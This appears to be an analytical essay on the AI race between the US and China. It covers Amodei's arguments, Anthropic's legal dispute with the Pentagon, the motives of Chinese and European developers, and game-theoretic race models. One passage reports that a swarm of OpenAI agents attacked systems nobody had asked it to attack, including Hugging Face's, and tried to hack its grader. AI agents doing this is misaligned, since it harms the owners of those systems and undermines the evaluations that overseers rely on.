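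They expect that to be difficult. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, advancing the frontier takes more resources than catching up with it, and followers can also learn from the leader's models. Spies could also steal the models. On a five-level security scale, where the top level means withstanding top-priority operations by well-resourced states, experts generally put AI companies at level two or three when the paper appeared. A government that saw a rival about to dominate it might also sabotage the rival's data centres or fire missiles at them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whose work on earlier general-purpose technologies suggests that such technologies seldom bring military dominance quickly.

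The most familiar reason to doubt the argument is nuclear deterrence. A country facing conquest by drones could threaten to respond with nuclear weapons, however capable the drones were. Amodei answers that powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or blind the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda, so gradually that there is never an obvious moment to retaliate. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but considers the stakes too high to rely on that. This precautionary argument would justify a good deal of spending on submarines and satellites as well as on AI.

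Recursive self-improvement is the more serious problem for the sceptics, because it could widen a small lead before anyone caught up. Amodei fears such a runaway advantage. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. That makes a wide gap easier to imagine than it was when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025.

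They had anticipated the objection, though. A government must control its AI to have a decisive advantage, and very rapid self-improvement makes losing control more likely. Amodei also warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Very rapid self-improvement is therefore among the developments most likely to leave nobody in control, even though it is also the one most likely to produce a decisive advantage.

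Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument reduces the expected benefit of racing only modestly, and they call the main question open. If dominance does require a wide gap, a narrow lead for either America or China would not determine whether the democracies are secure. There would still be a case for preventing a large Chinese lead, but a much weaker one for rushing to protect every month of the American lead.

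### Would a dangerous AI obey its government?

Bauschard sees a contradiction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei warns there that AI might escape human control, yet he assumes that the same kind of system will obey the Chinese state.

The essay's main example of danger involves an American company, OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of its agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

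The passage that Bauschard quotes contains a reasonable reply. Amodei says that Chinese projects will run the risks of misalignment, and that even if they avoid them, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily. It is consistent to fear both outcomes, because a government does not know in advance whether a rival's AI will obey, and it could be harmed in either case.

But both possibilities apply to American AI too. The argument therefore holds only if American developers are better than Chinese ones at keeping control, and Amodei says they are carefully preventing the risks that Chinese projects will run. *2028* offers some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations. When American government testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with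 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

Those figures measure how easily a user can misuse a model, not whether the model pursues aims of its own. American companies have a less favorable record on the second question. The swarm belonged to an American company, and Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

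Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he believes that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first loses along with everyone else. He wants each country to keep developing "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for specific purposes, and to forbid AGI until its developers can guarantee its safety quantitatively. He expects both the United States and China to do this out of self-interest.

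Amodei's best argument is that keeping chips from autocracies would give democracies a large enough lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic adds in *2028* that a neck-and-neck race would push companies on both sides to release models sooner and make governments reluctant to regulate. This would be a good reason to want a lead if companies use it to work on safety rather than to get further ahead.

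### Would a democratic lead be safer?

*Current Affairs*, an American political magazine, disputes that democracies can be trusted with such power. In a critique of Amodei, it objects that he wants to give a terrible technology to the world's most lethal military, and it finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simplistic.

*The Adolescence of Technology* ranks democratic governments as the second-greatest danger and admits that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. He considers fully autonomous weapons a harder case because they can also defend a democracy, as drones have defended Ukraine.

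The argument requires only that democracies be safer owners of AGI than autocracies, not that they be completely safe. Elections, courts and a free press give citizens of democracies ways to resist that people in China mostly lack. But an American lead would not by itself protect people in China, since a government can watch its own citizens with models well behind the frontier. Amodei hopes that a dominant coalition could also contain autocracies and limit their abuses, but he says much less about how it would limit abuses inside a country with nuclear weapons.

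### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Amodei's rule was tested in a dispute with the American government, the one he most wants to arm. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the federal district court in northern California, sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

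That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei explained by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, he had written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution, and that AI could now turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

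On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it didn't, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

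The democratic argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters elect the president but not the heads of AI companies, so the law should decide what the armed forces may do. Joel Thayer makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but disagreed that a company must sell its product for every use the law has not yet forbidden.

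Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found the government's conduct inconsistent with real fear of sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law for companies essential to national security, and afterwards his department was still telling Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin set aside the designation but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

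But in the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude on 25 September by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, much depended on the wording of the laws. The law before Lin covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without bad intent. It also found no retaliation, since the Pentagon had acted over a contract term and had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy.

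The two courts also described Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin wrote that the limits on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see what the Pentagon was doing. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had been worried about things like foreign sabotage, and that the ruling would let the government treat a contractor as a security threat for refusing its demands.

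On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the Trump administration urged the court to refuse, according to Jared Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Anthropic remained excluded from the Pentagon's systems and contract work while the petition was pending.

The result is mostly discouraging for the premise about influence. Anthropic had a frontier model, a top-secret security clearance and a customer who praised its product, and it still could not keep two restrictions. Hegseth had already ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI must allow any lawful use, so a careful supplier that refuses loses the business to one that agrees. But the Pentagon did accept the restrictions for a time and negotiated over them for months, which it would hardly have done if it had not wanted Anthropic's models.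 Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The dispute is also mixed evidence about democracies. The executive branch of the leading democracy punished a company that would not help with mass surveillance of Americans, although the government had asked only for lawful uses. A judge then publicly ruled against the government, which is the kind of check Amodei's argument relies on. Neither ruling could settle his worry that current law does not cover AI surveillance. In June he asked Congress to stop agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk and analysing it with AI, and to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

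Anthropic has had more success with state legislatures. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped to pass laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI developers to be more open about safety. In January, he had written that policymakers in Washington had largely rejected even its simplest proposals. But when Lin ruled in August, the government was discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos in a range of sensitive work.

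## Do developers in China and Europe reason the same way?

Amodei's argument that democracies should lead in AI assumes that China is also trying to build AGI. Its leading AI companies are, and Alibaba wants to build superintelligence after that. But a company can want AGI without caring much whether it gets there before the Americans. Chinese founders often talk about building AGI and catching up, but rarely about what would happen if the United States had it first.

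### What Chinese founders say they want

Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek with the fortune he made from a hedge fund, High-Flyer. In July 2024 he gave a rare long interview to the Chinese outlet Waves, which appears in English in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. The interviewer asked why DeepSeek had redesigned the structure of its models when most Chinese companies copied Meta's. Liang replied that copying made sense for a company that wanted to sell applications, "but our destination is AGI".

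Liang thought China's real gap with the United States was between originality and imitation, rather than the one or two years people often cite. For thirty years, he said, Chinese companies had waited for Western inventions and made money by applying them, and he wanted China to start contributing. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power, with weaker model designs and training methods doubling the requirement and less efficient use of data doubling it again.

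Liang had plenty of national ambition, but he did not claim that American AGI would endanger China. He complained that Washington's ban on advanced chips was holding back DeepSeek, which had enough money.

Liang sounded much the same when he spoke to investors for four hours in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. Minutes of the meeting leaked in July, and neither he nor the company had confirmed them when Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* was published. It reported that DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and hoped to cut the gap to between three and six months. Liang is therefore competing with the Americans, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* finds that he does not sound as if he is racing against time. His researchers rarely work overtime and choose about half of their own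 projects. Nobody at the meeting raised the dangers of AGI.

*Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), The Low Down's translation of selected questions and answers, shows that Liang's technical expectations are close to Amodei's. Liang said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help build the one after it, and that AI would make progress non-linear. This is the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei, but Liang presented it as the fastest route to AGI and did not discuss how it would affect the balance of power. He also expected AGI to come gradually, with no critical point. Investors are a poor audience for talk of catastrophe, but they might have welcomed patriotic urgency, which Liang expressed mainly about Chinese chips.

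Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has gone further than Liang in public. In a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, translated in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and was only a step towards artificial superintelligence. He described three stages, in which AI first learns from human writing, then acts in the world with tools, and finally learns directly from raw data and improves its own design. After that, Wu said, human progress would accelerate. In the commentary *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, afraw (2025), who watched the speech, called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence.

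Wu agrees with Amodei that AGI is coming whatever anyone does, but he mentions no rival country or danger in his speech. On the same day, Alibaba announced a partnership with the American company Nvidia. Wu's reason for hurrying was commercial, since he expected only five or six huge cloud platforms to eventually supply the world's AI, and Alibaba plans to be one of them. It had committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) to AI infrastructure over three years and expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

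Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, wants to surpass the American company OpenAI. In a February 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, he discussed what that would take and said he wanted to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the business sense of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. He also believed that AGI would be "inherently global" and, within 50 years, as ordinary a commodity as electricity.

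At AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Yang came closest to answering the worry about danger. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot, Kimi, to argue that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not stop progress. This is a reason to build AGI even without a rival. His emphasis evidently depends on his audience. When he spoke to People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he put more stress on the nation, hoping to contribute "greater Chinese insights and strength" to innovation worldwide.

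Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, listed its shares in Hong Kong that month. It told investors that its founders had started it in 2019 to pursue AGI in China, and warned them that AGI was at an early stage and might not succeed. Its spending suggests that it is serious about the goal. In 2024 Z.ai spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development, seven times its revenue, and it planned to put about 70% of the money from the listing into research on general-purpose models.

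At AGI-Next, Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, warned his colleagues not to take too much comfort in their successes with open models. He said the gap with the United States might be widening, because American companies kept most of their models closed. Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that Chinese AI leaders put their chance of taking the lead at 20% at most. Tang made modest requests of government, asking for less pressure on start-ups and fairer competition between large and small firms, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. OpenAI, by contrast, had linked nearly every request in its 2025 submission to the threat from China.

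Chinese founders may still care about the contest between the two countries. They speak less freely than Americans do, and a company that needs foreign chips and customers has good reason not to sound hostile. But the difference may have a simpler explanation. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have all said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, so they have to explain why they build it anyway, and a dangerous rival is a good reason to give. Liang and Wu have given no comparable warning in these talks, so they don't have to explain why they build it.

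### Is the Chinese state racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's priorities may differ from those of the companies. Its main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread AI through the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, published the plan in August 2025. It sets targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's “AI+” Policy* describes the ambition as turning AI into infrastructure, like water or electricity, rather than winning a symbolic race.

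The state also spends fairly little on frontier models. Its national AI investment fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone planned to spend over three years. When DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan in May 2026, the fund put in 1 billion and Liang put in 20 billion himself, according to Sinocism (2026). Even though the state fund was investing, Liang told the investors that the government "won't give me a single cent". ChinaTalk interprets this to mean that Beijing would not rescue DeepSeek if it failed.

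China's initial refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that its government is not in a hurry to reach AGI, since a government in a hurry would presumably take the best chips on offer. Officials seem to have been willing to give up some speed to build up a domestic chip industry.

The chip programme is also the best evidence for the opposing view. The third round of the state's semiconductor fund, from May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, nearly six times as much as the AI fund. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called for a nationwide effort to master advanced chips and basic software. If it succeeds, the United States will lose its main way of slowing China's AI companies. For now, those companies depend on foreign hardware. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese frontier training relied largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which companies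 accessed through partners abroad.

But China would want its own chips even if nobody were pursuing AGI, because its phone makers, carmakers and armed forces all need them and American export controls have made foreign supplies unreliable. At the same study session, Xi also told officials to concentrate on applications. The chip programme therefore shows that China wants to be independent, but it is much weaker evidence of what China would do with that independence.

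Official Chinese references to AGI are hard to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention both to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. The phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot. Readers can therefore take the statement as evidence of a race to AGI or of an industrial policy, depending on which they expect to find.

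Two signs of change appeared in 2026: the state fund's stake in DeepSeek, and the Beijing city government starting to celebrate its local companies in competitive terms. In March, the city government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presented Z.ai's listing as putting the city at the front of a global "race" in large models. City publicists tend to boast, so this is weak evidence about national strategy.

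The larger change was in Chinese companies' capabilities. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July surprised people in Washington who had expected China to need many more months to match Claude Mythos, according to Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). The Chinese government had shown little interest in AGI when it seemed remote, but it might think differently once a company in Beijing was close to building it.

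In September 2026 the American commentator Hanania asked why Beijing was not already slowing AI research, given how readily it suppresses other things it considers harmful, even smoking and dancing in a video game trailer. Officials may not find the danger convincing, or they may find it convincing but want the economic growth more. A government racing towards superintelligence would not slow down either, so Beijing's inaction is consistent with a race but only weak evidence for one.

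The evidence fits a Chinese state that wants AI throughout its economy and a supply of chips that nobody can cut off. There is little sign of a crash programme to build AGI. Outsiders might not see a secret one, but it would need an enormous amount of compute, the resource China most lacks.

### Did the race begin as a Western story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race to AGI between the United States and China began largely as a Western story. He considers the story risky because believing in a race may lead people to start one.

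He takes the reasoning behind it seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on what the strong version has to assume, including that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep or widen its lead indefinitely. He considers it plausible that such a point exists, but he objects to treating China as already racing towards it.

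The order of events mostly supports him. American technologists were citing China's 2030 plan as a threat in 2017, and Altman's op-ed on democratic and authoritarian AI came out 14 months before Wu's speech on superintelligence. The story of two governments racing for AGI came mainly from the US, but the ambition to build it arose in both countries. Z.ai dates its pursuit of AGI to 2019, and Liang and Yang had both declared the goal by the time Altman's op-ed appeared.

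The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that motives hardly matter. Even if DeepSeek built AGI out of pure curiosity, the Chinese state could take control of it, and Liang could not challenge the state in court the way Anthropic challenged the Pentagon. Beijing could also change its policy in weeks, while its rivals would need years to build the chips and data centres to respond. On this view, the United States should plan around what Chinese companies can build, regardless of their founders' stated motives.

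This is a good reason to watch Chinese laboratories closely and to want some lead over them. It is a weaker reason to rush, because it concerns what Beijing might do later. If the Chinese state has not yet decided to race, American behaviour could affect its decision, and Washington could encourage it to race by announcing that the race is already on.

### Why do Chinese companies give their models away?

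Chinese companies have published their best models for years, which one would not expect from a country trying to keep AGI for itself. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Waves in 2024 that secrecy gives only temporary protection, since rivals had caught up even with OpenAI. He said DeepSeek's real advantage was a team that knew how to innovate, and that publishing helped attract such people because researchers enjoy seeing others build on their work.

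Alibaba also has a commercial reason to give its models away. Wu wants Qwen to be the "Android" of AI. Google gives Android to phone makers and earns money from the services that run on it, and Alibaba can similarly give away models and sell the cloud computing that many users then need. By September 2025, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 600 million times and made over 170,000 variants. DeepSeek earns nothing when companies run its models on their own servers, so it sells access to the copies it hosts. It charged about 28 cents for an amount of V4 Flash output that cost $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

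Openness also makes up for a lack of trust. A German hospital might hesitate to send patient records to DeepSeek in Hangzhou, but it can download the company's model and run it on its own computers, so DeepSeek never sees the data and cannot cut off the service. The hospital still has to trust how DeepSeek trained the model, because it cannot tell from the published parameters what biases or hidden behaviour the training produced.

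The shortage of chips is probably as important as any of this. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Qwen, said at AGI-Next that American computing power might exceed China's by 10 to 100 times, and that OpenAI could devote a huge amount of it to research while Alibaba used most of its own to serve customers. A customer who runs Qwen on its own machines uses none of Alibaba's chips. The shortage also influenced which models Alibaba released. Lin's team had built a very small one for cheap internal experiments, and a junior colleague persuaded him to publish it so that students with little computing power could finish their degrees.

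Open models may also help Chinese chipmakers. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), Yang said in March 2026 that hardware companies often have to prove their improvements on open models such as his Kimi K2.5. If engineers everywhere tune their systems for Chinese models, Huawei has a clearer target to design for. According to the leaked minutes, Liang said DeepSeek bought Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic alternative to Nvidia.

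The Chinese state encourages open-source AI. The AI Plus plan supports open-source development, and the Beijing city government lists open source among the main attractions of Chinese AI for foreign investors. Free models also suit a national government that presents itself to developing countries as the generous alternative to the United States.

*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, as saying that American laboratories were "clearly worried". He thought their chief executives would not be lobbying Washington against open-weight models unless they saw the models as serious competition. Krikorian has a stake in this argument because Mozilla has championed open software for decades, and the laboratories have a stake in it too.

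If a Chinese company published an AGI-level model, the Chinese government would not have a monopoly on it, because the US government could download it the same day. A terrorist group could download it too, and anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model. Chinese companies may not keep publishing their models, however. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, promised in 2024 that the company would not become closed, but a company gives up more by publishing once it leads the field, and the government could forbid the release of a model it considered too valuable. Some Chinese companies have already begun to withhold parts of their work.

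### Europe's fear of dependence

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, the leading European developer, builds frontier models but says he does not believe in AGI. Mensch, who left Google DeepMind to found Mistral in 2023, told the New York Times in April 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that he was an atheist. He was more concerned that American AI companies would shape other countries' cultures.

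Mistral argues from sovereignty, a country's ability to make its own decisions about the technology it relies on. It expects companies, ministries and armies to run much of their work on AI soon. Whoever supplies the model can raise the price, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and a foreign supplier has to obey a foreign government. Mistral concludes that Europe needs capable models that it can run on its own computers, from a company under European law.

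The US government's delay of Claude Fable 5's release and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made the case for European AI models more persuasive. If the Pentagon cannot rely on an American AI company, the French army has more reason to worry about relying on one. In January, France's armed forces ministry had announced an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.

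Mistral can give Europe only partial sovereignty in AI. It trains on Nvidia's chips, so American export rules could still affect it, and Europe has little AI compute. Europe does have some leverage through ASML, which became Mistral's largest shareholder in September 2025. The sovereignty argument is also a good sales pitch for Mistral, as the China argument was for OpenAI, so it deserves the same suspicion.

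Other middle powers have reached similar conclusions. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models, and Swiss public universities released an open model, Apertus, the following month. Lin's experience with Qwen, which he described at AGI-Next, helps to explain why. When he asked some Korean developers why they had not used Qwen, they replied that it understood no Korean. He was hurt, looked into it and found the problem easy to fix. Friends in Pakistan later pressed him to add Urdu because they had no large model they could use. Both groups had to wait for a foreign company to support their language.

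For a country with little money, the obvious alternative to building a model is to download a Chinese one. Nobody can revoke access to the downloaded copy, and local engineers can adapt it. But the country would still rely on Alibaba or DeepSeek for the next version, and would inherit whatever effects Chinese censorship had on the model's training. A government that wants to avoid depending on either bloc has to keep some ability to train models itself.

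Europe can address this fear without being first, as long as it has a model good enough that losing access to the best American one would be a nuisance rather than a crisis. But that standard rises as the best models improve, so the leaders still determine how fast Mistral has to improve. The fear also grows when the Americans succeed. For a French minister, joining Amodei's coalition could mean relying on Washington's goodwill for the most important technology in the economy, and a larger American lead could persuade more countries to build their own models.

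### The rivals compared

The developers' public statements suggest the following differences. The entries for DeepSeek rely partly on the leaked minutes.

| Developer | What it fears or competes with | What it seeks | The pace it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Autocracies, above all the Chinese Communist Party | A lead for democracies in safe, powerful AI | Slower across the industry, while keeping the lead |
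| OpenAI | Google at first, then China | AGI that benefits everyone | Faster in 2025; open to tools for slowing down by mid-2026 |
| DeepSeek | Remaining a follower and imitator | AGI through original, open research | Steady, with the gap cut to three to six months |
| Alibaba | Missing a place among the few global cloud platforms | Superintelligence | Fast, with heavy investment |
| Moonshot | OpenAI, as a competitor | AGI and a product that everybody uses | No stopping out of fear |
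| Z.ai | A widening gap with closed American models | AGI developed in China | Sustained, long-term research |
| Mistral | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Models that customers control | Fast enough to remain a usable substitute |

If China stopped work on AGI, Anthropic and OpenAI would lose one of their main reasons for hurrying. An American halt would have less effect on the reasons Alibaba and Moonshot give, since Wu would still want his cloud platform and Yang would still think AGI was too much to give up.

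## When does racing make sense if a disaster would hit everyone?

A developer who believes that rushing makes a worldwide disaster more likely can still decide to rush, but only if it thinks that a rival's victory would be very bad and that speed would do a lot to prevent it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to put numbers on both beliefs. The numbers in this field are mostly invented, but working through them shows which beliefs a decision to race depends on.

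### A worked example

Suppose two developers are trying to build AGI, and each can either go fast or be careful. All the figures are illustrative. If a careful developer wins, its AGI has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If a fast one wins, the chance is 20%. Two developers that make the same choice each win half the time, but a fast one beats a careful one 80% of the time.

Each developer values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures how bad it thinks that would be. An e of 0 means the developer doesn't mind who builds safe AGI, while an e of 1 means it thinks a rival's safe AGI would be as bad as a disaster.

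If both are careful, for example, each wins half the time and the winner's AGI is safe 95% of the time. Each side's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.95 × 1 for winning plus 0.5 × 0.95 × (1 − e) for losing, or 0.95 − 0.475e. The other combinations work the same way.

| Developer | Rival | Chance of disaster | Developer's payoff | If e = 0.1 | If e = 0.3 | If e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
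| Fast | Careful | 17% | 0.83 − 0.19e | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Careful | Fast | 17% | 0.83 − 0.64e | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | 0.80 − 0.40e | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.48 |

When e is below 0.125, a developer does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It would be nearly as happy to see the rival succeed, so it has no reason to add to the danger.

When e is between 0.125 and about 0.42, each developer should do what the other does. For example, when e is 0.3, a developer with a careful rival gets 0.81 by being careful and 0.77 by being fast. With a fast rival, it gets 0.64 by being careful and 0.68 by being fast. Mutual care and mutual speed are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. Which one they reach depends on trust. When e is 0.3, a developer should be careful only if it is at least 55% sure that its rival will be.

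When e is above about 0.42, each side does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. At an e of 0.8, a side that goes fast gets 0.68 instead of 0.57 against a careful rival, and 0.48 instead of 0.32 against a fast one. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides go fast and get 0.48 each, although they would get 0.57 each if both were careful.

By the same arithmetic, going fast against a careful rival is the better choice as long as the fast developer's chance of causing a disaster is below roughly 5% plus 36% times e. Someone with an e of 0.5 would accept a risk of up to 23%, and someone with an e of 1 would accept up to 41%. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that government officials might also tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

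The best choice also depends heavily on how much speed helps. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 60% of the time, being careful would be best for any e below 0.75, and going fast would always be best only for e above about 0.95. So someone who greatly fears a rival can still have good reason to be careful if speed barely improves the odds of winning.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar tables to argue against racing. They start with a prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind: 3 each if nobody races, 4 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind, and 2 each if both race. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added dangers, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner would dominate.

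Racing alone then earns the same as mutual restraint. If the rival races, racing too earns 1 instead of 0. With these payoffs, a country with any doubt about its rival's restraint would race. Their case for restraint therefore needs another premise, such as their claim that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely.

### More teams, more hostility, more information

The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates OpenAI. In it, any number of developers compete, and each can choose any level of safety.

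Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. A team with a capability of 1.4 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with a capability of 1.0 and a safety level of 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winner's AGI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 − s, in this case 70%. The payoffs are the same as in the worked example, and e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, again runs from 0 to 1.

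When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking. When μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable and any team can overtake the others by dropping its precautions, so they all end up taking none.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. At safety level s, a team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. With n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases it adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(e × n). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose total safety. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%, because each team will probably lose and so gains less from being careful.

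The formulas for better-informed teams are longer. With μ at 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer in this model, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous. But extra teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and hostility (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

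The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks. So does a leader that learns its rival is close behind, because small cuts in safety could now decide the race. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. If e is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, while a leader with a lead of 1 can be completely safe.

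That is close to Amodei's argument for keeping chips from China, that a larger lead gives democracies room to be careful. But the leader in the model gives up its whole lead for safety because winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly. An AI company with a wide lead can sell more, raise more money and hire better researchers, so it has reasons to keep some of that lead.

### When the racers are states

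In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so luck plays no part. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes luck in a model of two states. It uses "decisiveness" to mean how reliably the better performer wins. By its formula, a state with a lead of 0.1 in performance wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 99% when it is 50.

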